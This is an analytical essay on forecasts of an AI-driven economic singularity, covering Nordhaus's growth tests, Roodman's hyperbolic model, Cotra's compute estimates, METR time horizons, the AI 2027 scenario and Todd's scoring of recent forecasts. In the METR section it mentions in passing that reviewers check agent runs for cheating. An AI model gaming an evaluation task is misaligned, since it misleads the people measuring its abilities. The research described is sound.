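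Nordhaus used the example of an aircraft to distinguish this from earlier automation. Going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but going from one to none means that pilots no longer limit output. He also thought that Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and economics, had missed the consequence of his own forecast. In 1965 Simon expected computers to do anything a person can do "in our time", yet he expected productivity to rise only at about its usual pace. Nordhaus replied that if computers could do everything, productivity would probably accelerate greatly.

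Growth might also accelerate if consumers spent more and more on the products that improve fastest. Nordhaus checked 89 categories of US consumer spending from 1929 onward and found that spending tended to shift slightly away from these products, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a strong shift toward them could only raise overall growth to the pace of the fastest industry, so it would not produce a singularity.

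### Six tests on US data

Nordhaus derived six tests from the production side of the model.

| Expected before a singularity | US evidence | Result | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Estimates on both sides of 1 | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth rises | Peaked in the 1950s | Negative | – |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive | About a century |
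| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative | – |
| Information capital takes a growing share of all capital | Rising slowly | Positive | Over a century |
| Unmeasured progress in computing shows up in the industries that use it | No general acceleration from 1987 to 2014 | Negative | – |

The elasticity matters most because the model produces a singularity only if it is above 1. Earlier estimates ranged from 0.7 to 1.25. For 1948 to 2014, Nordhaus estimated it at 1.08 if technology had favoured neither capital nor labour, but 0.66 if he allowed for a steady bias. He wrote that the data gave little or no indication of which assumption was right. For information capital alone, the elasticity was above 1 over the whole period since 1929. For computers it fell to 0.6 between 2000 and 2015, so as computers got cheaper, firms spent a smaller share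 of their capital on them.

The productivity test is the clearest failure. Total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by only 1.0 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014, well below its pace in the 1950s. Nordhaus admits that faster growth would have been weak evidence of an approaching singularity, since productivity can accelerate for reasons unrelated to computing.

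Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, thought the statistics were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus answered that businesses buy 77 per cent of information technology. If statisticians miss improvements in an airline's computers, the airline will seem to produce more flights from the same inputs, so its measured productivity will jump. He looked for such jumps across American industry and found exceptional productivity growth only in computer and electronics manufacturing, at 8 per cent a year.

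Productivity figures could still miss some progress in products that consumers buy directly, which make up about 2.5 per cent of the economy. The 2017 draft gives 0.025 percentage points as the amount by which total productivity growth would be too low if these products' improvement were understated by 10 per cent a year. This is an arithmetic error. The correct figure is 0.25 points, a quarter of the growth measured for 2000 to 2014. The correction weakens Nordhaus's answer to Varian somewhat, but 10 per cent was meant as an upper limit, and an extra quarter of a point would not turn the slowdown into explosive growth.

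### Why the passing tests gave a century

In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 per cent. Nordhaus's projection implies that the share was about 40 per cent in 2015, and it had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year. The remaining 40 points would therefore take

40 ÷ 0.47 = 85 years

which gives 2100. Starting the trend in a different year moves the date by up to twenty years either way. He extended the share of information capital in the same way and found that it would not reach 80 per cent within a century.

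This is a discovery-rate estimate in form, though its distance and rate describe the economy rather than the state of AI research. It has the usual weakness of assuming a constant rate. Nordhaus was testing the hypothesis that change will speed up, and a straight line through fifteen years of data can't show an acceleration that has yet to begin. In his own simulation, growth went from ordinary to beyond the top of the chart in only seventy years. The tests are better evidence that no singularity was under way in 2014 than that none could happen before 2100.

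### The same indicators in 2026

Recent official figures are available for two of the indicators. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour grew by 2.1 per cent between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. That matches the average annual growth since 1947, according to the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It is faster than the 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019, but only about a tenth of Nordhaus's 20 per cent.

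A single quarter can give a very different impression. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the annualised figure for the third quarter alone. It also reports that the bureau had raised its second-quarter figure from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent. That 0.7-point revision is a third of the long-run growth rate, so one good quarter is weak evidence of an acceleration.

Labour's share of income fits the singularity hypothesis better. The Tribune reports that it was 53.0 per cent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. In September the bureau put the second-quarter share at 52.8 per cent, then also a record low, so it must since have revised that figure upward. A labour share of 53 per cent leaves 47 per cent for capital. Nordhaus's trend would have given capital about 45 per cent by 2026, so its share has risen slightly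 faster than he projected, if the two series are close enough to compare. At 0.47 points a year, the remaining 33 points to 80 per cent would take another 70 years, until 2096, so eleven more years of data have hardly changed the projected date.

Computing may not be responsible for the fall in labour's share. The share would also fall if large companies gained the power to charge higher prices, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that companies outside finance earned 17.8 per cent more profit per unit of output in the second quarter than a year earlier. Nordhaus himself warned that housing and measurement problems might account for much of the earlier rise in capital's share.

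Ordinary productivity growth doesn't rule out an approaching singularity either. AI research employs a tiny part of the workforce, so even if it became much faster, output per hour would not rise noticeably until other industries adopted the results. The figures show that AI has not yet transformed the US economy as a whole, so anyone who says that a singularity has begun must mean something narrower than Nordhaus did.

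### Eighteen times as many researchers

Nordhaus simply assumed that information capital would improve by 10 per cent a year, but someone has to make those improvements. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured how much research such progress takes. They treat growth as the product of two quantities:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

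The main example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. The number of components on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but sustaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher therefore contributed about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate. The same pattern appears in crop yields, medicine and individual companies. In the US economy as a whole, research productivity has been halving about every thirteen years. These figures measure something very like the complexity brake, for which Paul Allen and Mark Greaves had offered only examples.

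Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier draft, objects to the word "harder". About 25 doublings since the early 1970s had made chips about 32 million times as dense. The next doubling would add 32 million times as many components to a given area as the first had, with only about 25 times as many researchers, by that draft's count. Measured in components, each researcher had become far more productive. The same problem of units affected Hanson's survey. But percentages are the right unit for forecasting runaway growth, because it depends on whether each doubling takes more or less time than the one before.

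### The condition for a runaway

Economists describe the relation between research and progress with an equation:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers raises growth by 74 per cent. The exponent β measures how fast improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.3, doubling the level of technology reduces growth by 19 per cent for the same research effort.

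As long as people do the research, S depends on how many researchers there are and who will pay them. If S stays constant and β is above zero, growth slows, and Moore's law held because the industry kept hiring more researchers.

AI could change this by making research effort depend on the technology itself. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same computers. Then S grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

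growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and growth is hyperbolic. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, AI keeps improving itself, but its growth rate falls. In the examples below, A starts at 1 and initially grows by 5 per cent a year.

| | λ = 0.8, β = 0.3 | λ = β | λ = 0.8, β = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reaches 4 | Year 20 | Year 28 | Year 40 |
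| A reaches 16 | Year 30 | Year 55 | Year 120 |
| A reaches 64 | Year 35 | Year 83 | Year 280 |
| Growth rate when A is 64 | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| A becomes infinite | Year 40 | Never | Never |

Each time A quadruples, the growth rate doubles in the first example, where λ − β is 0.5, and halves in the last, where λ − β is −0.5.

Falling research productivity doesn't by itself prevent a runaway. Moore's law is the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find. Yet chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each doubling took only about 15 per cent more researchers than the last. That implies λ is about five times β, so Moore's law would have accelerated sharply if denser chips had supplied research effort in proportion to their density. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues put β at about 3 if λ is 1, a ratio of about a third, which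 is well below the threshold for a runaway.

Estimates of the ratio of λ to β for AI software fall on both sides of 1. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and more than 1 for several other kinds of software. The ratio is hard to measure because research effort and software quality have both been rising fairly smoothly for years, so many combinations of λ and β fit the data.

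The ratio determines whether growth accelerates, while how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β and on the initial growth rate. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2, the same as Forethought's median. A then becomes infinite in year 200 if growth starts at 5 per cent a year, but in year 10 if it starts at 100 per cent, a more realistic pace for AI software.

The assumption that S rises in proportion to A is also uncertain. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and large experiments take a lot of computing. If the supply of computers stayed fixed while the software improved, the AI might spend much of its time waiting for results, and S would rise more slowly than A. If revenue from better AI also paid for more computers, S could rise faster than A. Companies only began to publish measurements of how much AI speeds up their research in 2026.

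### Twelve thousand years of growth

David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, studied a much longer record in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), which estimates the value of everything the world produced each year from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In 1990 dollars, the series begins at $1.6 billion, based on four million people living at a subsistence level of $400 a year each, and ends at about $74 trillion. Most of the early figures are educated guesses based on population.

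On average, the world economy grew faster as it became larger. Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted a hyperbolic curve to population in 1960, and Roodman found that a similar curve fits output very well. To allow for chance events such as the Black Death, he built a model in which growth depends on the size of the economy but also varies at random, and ran it 10,000 times from 2019. Under this model, output is almost certain to become infinite eventually. In the median run this happens in 2047, with a 95 per cent range of sixteen years either way.

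Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable, but he doesn't believe that output will become infinite. He thinks the economy might grow explosively, most plausibly because of AI, or might collapse. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the same kind of model produced a sudden rise followed by a crash.

He explains the acceleration with an example. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, which adds four units to each input and triples it from 2 to 6. Output rises ninefold, to 36. If the example continues for another generation, each input rises from 6 to 42 and output grows 49-fold.

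Standard growth theory avoids this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, no matter how rich the world becomes. Roodman argues that this assumption is implausible, because richer societies spend more on research, and that economists adopted it partly because it produces steady growth.

The model fits the modern period poorly. The economy grew faster in the nineteenth century than the model predicts, and all four data points since 1990 are lower than predicted. The gap has probably widened since. The curve through Roodman's projected values grows at an annual rate of about 1.8 divided by the number of years left until 2047, which is 6 per cent in 2019 and about 9 per cent at the end of 2026. The world economy has been growing by about 3 per cent a year. Even so, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2026) gives a median date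 of 2047, whereas the conventional expectation is that growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less.

### Why the two readings disagree

Roodman's curve passes 20 per cent growth around 2038, some sixty years before Nordhaus's projection does, so their different targets, infinite output and 20 per cent growth, don't fully explain the gap between their dates. Part of the reason is that Nordhaus used US data, mostly from after 1948, when growth was steady and then slowed. Roodman's record covers twelve thousand years, so the acceleration dominates and the last few decades count for little. Neither of them misreads the data. But if the world economy goes through long periods of steady growth with abrupt changes between them, as Roodman's trouble with the nineteenth century suggests, neither a trend within one period nor a smooth curve through all of them is a good guide to when the next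 will begin.

They also disagree about what would cause the acceleration. In Nordhaus's model, technology improves at a fixed rate and growth accelerates only if computing replaces labour. In Roodman's, growth accelerates because a richer world makes more discoveries. Nordhaus knew of such models and gave two reasons why growth economists had not taken their predictions seriously: productivity had not accelerated in recent years, and the models left out diminishing returns to research. Roodman replied to the second point that growth can explode even when ideas are getting harder to find, because the world can also afford more research than ever.

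His answer to the first is less convincing. Much of the long acceleration came from the loop between population and technology that Scott Alexander saw in von Foerster's equation, and that loop has weakened as world population growth has halved since 1968. Fitting a curve to the whole record means assuming that the loop still works. Research spending has only partly replaced it, since money can train more researchers but can't quickly create more people. For now, that limit makes Nordhaus's short record more relevant than Roodman's long one. If AI can do research as well as people can, the limit will disappear and Roodman's record will become the better guide.

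According to Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth, Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Roodman's, used the same growth threshold to define transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year. She estimated the chance of it at about 50 per cent by 2050 and 80 per cent by 2100. Her median date is much closer to Roodman's than to Nordhaus's, though she reached it by estimating how much computing it would take to train such an AI.

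## Why forecasts shortened as language models improved, 2022 to early 2026

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train transformative AI and projected when somebody could afford it, which gave a median date of 2050. Hans Moravec had also compared computers with brains, but he estimated when a cheap machine could run a mind. Training a mind takes far more computing than running one, because a neural network has to process an enormous number of examples to learn.

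### The cost of training a mind

Nobody knew how much computing the training would need, so Cotra spread her probability over six hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Training would need as much computing as | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain performs between birth and adulthood, with an allowance for less efficient learning | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network needs if it gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
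| Medium horizon | The same network needs if feedback takes hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network needs if feedback takes weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network needs if it has about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems have performed since the first animals | 10% |

The last 10 per cent went to the possibility that training would need more than any of these. The three middle hypotheses differ because

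training computation = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

A network trained to predict the next word gets feedback immediately, while one trained to run a company might get each result only after a year. The computing needed for training increases in proportion to that delay.

Cotra then assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years, and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1 per cent of US output. If the computing needed also halves every two and a half years, the computing effectively available doubles 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 times a year. A thousandfold error in the estimate of computing needed is about ten doublings, so as long as spending is below its ceiling,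 the error moves the forecast date by less than eight years.

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 and raised her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from about 15 to 35 per cent. One reason was that she had lowered her threshold to AI that could automate research, especially AI research, and expected the rest of the transformation to follow. She had also come to think that training with quick feedback might be enough, which in her model makes the forecast nearly eight years earlier than training with medium-horizon feedback. Language models had kept improving as companies made them larger, and she had seen no strong evidence that this would stop.

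Algorithms improved much faster than Cotra had assumed. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. The computing used in the largest training runs was also growing four- to fivefold a year. Together, these trends doubled effective computing about 3.7 times a year, almost three times the pace in Cotra's model after 2025. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes eleven months instead of two and a half years.

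In Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, one reader discussing her work suspected that social pressure had pushed such estimates later, but admitted this is hard to test. The same reader used to believe that people who hoped to live to see AI set the dates too early.

### Hinton and Hofstadter

Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told CBS in March 2023 that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less. By May, when he left Google, he gave a range of 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

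Hinton gave two reasons. The first was that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had perhaps a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet stored far more facts than any person knows. He concluded that its way of learning might be better than the brain's. The second was that digital minds can share what they learn. A thousand copies of a network can train on different subjects and then combine the changes to their connections, while people have to explain things to one another in words.

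Douglas Hofstadter had doubted in 2008 that a singularity would come in the next couple of centuries. In June 2022 he was still unimpressed. He described in *The Economist* how GPT-3, when asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, answered October 2016. A year later he said in an interview that he expected AI to eclipse people soon. Part of him thought "soon" meant five years, part of him thought twenty, and part had no idea. He had believed that deep thought requires loops, and was shaken to see it come from networks that pass signals in one direction only. (A language model does have one loop, since it reads each word it has produced before choosing the next.)

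Both men changed opinions they had held in public for years, which makes their testimony stronger evidence than a lifelong enthusiast's. Their forecasts are proximity estimates: they saw what the systems of 2022 and 2023 could do and judged that the goal was closer than they had thought, without calculating a rate of progress. Because they were reacting to much the same systems, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

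### Two questions on Metaculus

Forecasts on Metaculus show the same shift month by month. The site has two long-running questions about general AI, and each requires a single system to meet four conditions.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Passes a text-only Turing test | Passes a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, against judges trying to expose it |
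| Knowledge | Gets 90% on sentences whose pronouns take common sense to interpret | Averages 90% on exam questions in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Problem-solving | Beats three-quarters of students on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance test | Solves 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Action | Explores all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assembles a complicated model car from its instructions |

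The forecast for weakly general AI fell from the early 2040s to the late 2020s during the spring of 2022. Google had just announced PaLM, a language model that could explain jokes, and DeepMind had announced Gato, a single network that performed 604 tasks. In 2020, the forecast put general AI about fifty years away. It stood at about 2040 at the end of 2022 and 2031 at the start of 2025, then moved later, to about 2033, during that year.

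These dates depend heavily on the conditions a system must meet. Language models reached the exam standard well before 2025, so the remaining conditions were the long Turing test and assembling the model car. A system that could do all of a programmer's work would still fail if it couldn't assemble the car. The forecasters also volunteer, and many follow AI closely because they expect a great deal from it.

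### Timing people to measure machines

In March 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, introduced a measure called the time horizon, which forecasters could extrapolate more directly. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours are a measure of the tasks' difficulty, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

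METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience, to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate instead. An AI agent then tries every task six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results, which amounts to

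chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^k)

where k measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. It reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about 36 seconds.

The first study covered 170 tasks and 13 models released since 2019. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), GPT-2, released in 2019, solved no task that took people more than a minute, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) recounts that the horizon had doubled about every seven months, and possibly every four months in 2024.

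METR extended the trend to a month of human work, 167 hours, and got a date between late 2028 and early 2031. Going from one hour to 167 takes 7.4 doublings. At seven months per doubling, the trend would reach 167 hours in the summer of 2029, and at four months, in September 2027.

Many readers took this as a forecast of human-level AI within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that the study hardly bears on AI that could replace most workers, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. An AI that can complete a month-long software task with a clear goal and an automatic test may still be unable to do other kinds of work.

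The trend then sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. A month of work is 2.6 doublings beyond 27 hours. At that rate, models would again reach it in September 2027, though the two sets of tasks are not strictly comparable.

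METR had found that an exponential curve fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But a doubling time that falls from seven months to under four doesn't fit a single exponential. A few years of data is too little to show whether the change happened once, when companies began training models to reason step by step, or whether doubling times will keep shrinking, as they would on a hyperbolic curve.

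Long horizons are also hard to measure. When METR (2026) enlarged its tests in January, only five of the 31 longest tasks had been timed with people doing them. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that February was about 14.5 hours, with a range of 6 to 98 hours. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete, and by May METR was calling any figure above 16 hours unreliable. The harder tasks introduced in November were a response to this problem.

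### How much of the gain carries over to messy work

METR's tasks are better defined than most jobs, with complete instructions and a test of success. The people whose working times set the length of each task are new to the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project might need far less time. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work, although it found similar exponential trends in other fields.

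Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, few scarce resources and few mistakes that can't be undone. He also complains that METR timed a small and biased sample of its own peers. That bias would affect the length of the horizons more than their growth rate. If the testers took twice as long as typical experts on every task, the corrected horizons would be half as long but would still double at the same pace. The growth rate would be wrong only if the bias differed between short and long tasks.

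In November 2026 METR added tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well for code and mathematics but much less well for decisions such as which line of research to pursue, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good.

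Ramez Naam, who had argued in 2014 that designing better minds gets harder too quickly for an intelligence explosion to occur, returned to the subject that month in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. It compares the benchmark with records of real work inside AI companies. At Google, agents succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes. At OpenAI, the length was about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted for faulty instructions and tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave lengths 41 times greater for Google and 33 times greater for OpenAI.

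A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by only about 18 months, the time five doublings take at the latest pace. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on the benchmark trend.

OpenAI's own data show faster progress at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could manage at a 23 per cent success rate had more than doubled in seven months. They improved quickly at long tasks that they still usually failed, but their reliability on short tasks improved slowly. Which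 of these matters more depends on how easily someone can check the work and try again.

### The AI 2027 scenario

On 3 April 2025, two weeks after METR's first study, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which an AI company automates its own research. Its authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland, and Scott Alexander. In the story, a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. It can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence follows by the end of that year.

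"AI 2027" used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. The first extended METR's trend to the time horizon such a system would need. The second started from the date when AI would match experts on a set of research-engineering tests, then added time for each remaining difference from real work, such as larger codebases and vaguer goals. Both methods allowed for AI speeding up the research along the way.

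The first method assigned much of the probability to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. Suppose the horizon starts at one hour, the first doubling takes four months, and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours then takes eleven doublings, or 27 months, compared with 44 months at a constant pace. Infinitely many doublings would take 40 months in total, so the growth is hyperbolic and the horizon becomes infinite at that point.

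A physicist who writes as "titotal" pointed out in June 2025 that such a curve makes the starting point nearly irrelevant. Starting the example's horizon at 3.6 seconds instead of an hour, a thousand times shorter, would add ten doublings but only eight months. The forecast depends mostly on the assumption that doublings get shorter. METR's later results give that assumption some support, but they don't show that the shortening will continue.

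For each step after the superhuman coder, the forecast estimated how long human researchers would need and divided that time by how much AI would speed them up. It estimated that people alone would typically take about four years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. If AI speeds up research fivefold at the start of that period and 25-fold at the end, with the speedup growing at a constant percentage rate, the four years shrink to about four months. This discovery-rate estimate depends almost entirely on a rate of AI-assisted research that nobody had yet observed.

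*AI 2027* described the course of events its authors thought most likely. Their median dates for the superhuman coder were later than the scenario's and varied by author. At the end of December 2025 they published a new model that put the full automation of coding in the early 2030s, about three years later than their old model had.

The main reason was that they now expected less help from AI in the years before it could do all the coding. A METR trial published in July 2025 supported this view. Its 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster.

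In early 2026 the forecasters also calculated that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the 23 months from April 2025 to March 2027 would become 35, delaying the superhuman coder only to March 2028. The change of model therefore explains more of the delay than the slow progress does. The forecasters have since revised their dates again, most recently in November 2026.

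The scenario's early accuracy is weak evidence for its later chapters, because its supporters and sceptics both expected roughly what happened in 2025 and 2026. In the forum discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, a commenter who accepts being called a sceptic says his expectations diverge significantly from the scenario only at the start of 2027. He stops believing it where an AI system becomes almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments.

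### Missing discoveries

Some well-known researchers kept later dates because they thought language models lacked something essential. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, wants systems that learn how the physical world works by watching it. He calculates that a four-year-old has taken in some 10^14 bytes through the eyes in about 16,000 waking hours. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. A person would need more than 100,000 years to read that text.

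LeCun also argued that language models must accumulate errors because they write one word at a time. If each word has a one in a thousand chance of taking the answer off course, a thousand-word answer has a 37 per cent chance of staying on course. This assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. Agents that write software now run their programs, read the error messages and try again, which is one reason horizons could grow from an hour to more than a day.

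LeCun thinks human-level AI requires a discovery that has not yet been made. Even so, in late 2024 he thought reaching it would take several years, if not a decade. That is far sooner than thirty years, though reporters often present him as the leading sceptic.

Rodney Brooks had told Martin Ford that human-level AI would come in 2200. In a September 2025 essay, he argued that humanoid robots would not learn to use their hands by watching videos of people, because videos don't record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and engineers have no comparable way to record or reproduce touch. His argument is strong for household work and nursing but matters much less for AI research, most of which happens on computers.

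The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", because networks that learn from statistics don't reason reliably or keep a stable picture of the world. He wanted to combine them with systems that manipulate explicit symbols. Two months later he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet, which Musk didn't accept. Marcus proposed to bet that by the end of 2029 AI would be able to do at most two of five things: explain a film, explain a novel, cook in any kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

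AI systems have since become good at several of these, though no robot can cook in an arbitrary kitchen. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus still says the forecasts of imminent human-level AI were "widely off the mark". He is right about the most aggressive forecasts, but the unreliability he described in 2022 didn't stop the systems from improving, so a weakness in current models is a poor guide to when progress will stop.

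### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave a different reason to expect a slow transformation. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and changing how people and organisations work. Factories gained little from electricity for about forty years, until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work around small electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the changes from AI to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators demand evidence of safety.

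Hinton's most famous error supports them. In 2016 he predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation from June 2026 that cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans, and that radiologists do much more than read them. He had based his idea of the profession on a former student who only read scans. AI did become good at reading scans, so his forecast was wrong mainly about how this would affect the job.

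Other businesses show a similar delay. Mint's *Here's how long it will take for AI to reach its potential* lists obstacles such as messy data, privacy and security worries, staff resistance, and the difficulty of redesigning an organisation. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania thinks people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been right, so he finds the lack of disruption more puzzling.

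A missing discovery would delay human-level AI, while slow adoption would delay the 20 per cent growth that William Nordhaus looked for. Slow adoption would hardly affect I. J. Good's feedback loop, because an AI company can use its own models to design better ones without waiting for hospitals to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the loop would produce runaway improvement, though that doubt doesn't follow from the history of electricity. They think AI needs real-world experience to keep improving, and that experience takes time to collect.

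### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, checked eighteen months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected an event in six to eighteen months when company leaders predicted it in six would have done quite well.

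| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's horizon at 80 per cent success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
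| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most other forecasters on both tests, but his guesses were still far too low. His worst miss was in mathematics, where he had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. He had assumed a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and unsolved ones. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who expected this progress, and Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

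Todd also traces his errors to two habits. He set many of his early forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, in case the faster one was temporary. He also treated equal point gains on tests as equal progress. When a test is new, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as a later rise from 10 to 20, so low scores can hide rapid improvement.

He judges *AI 2027* to be among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace it predicted. Its revenue figure, however, was too low.

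Other forecasters came much closer over a shorter period. In the survey of predictions for 2025 that Epoch AI scored, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. For Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the forecast was 62 per cent and the result was 82.

Todd's results are good evidence that AI was improving faster than most people expected, but the rows of his table are not independent, because a single cause, such as better training in step-by-step reasoning, could raise the scores in mathematics and programming, lengthen METR's horizon and increase revenue at the same time. Most of the technical tests also have answers that a computer can check, and AI has improved fastest on tasks of that kind. However, most people correctly expected AI to have little effect on output and employment by now.

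AI systems reached the FrontierMath score Todd expected for 2030 more than three years early, but that doesn't justify moving a singularity forecast forward by the same amount. Test scores can rise quickly without AI becoming able to run a research programme. None of the questions Todd scored covered how much faster AI makes AI research, or whether that speed-up will grow.

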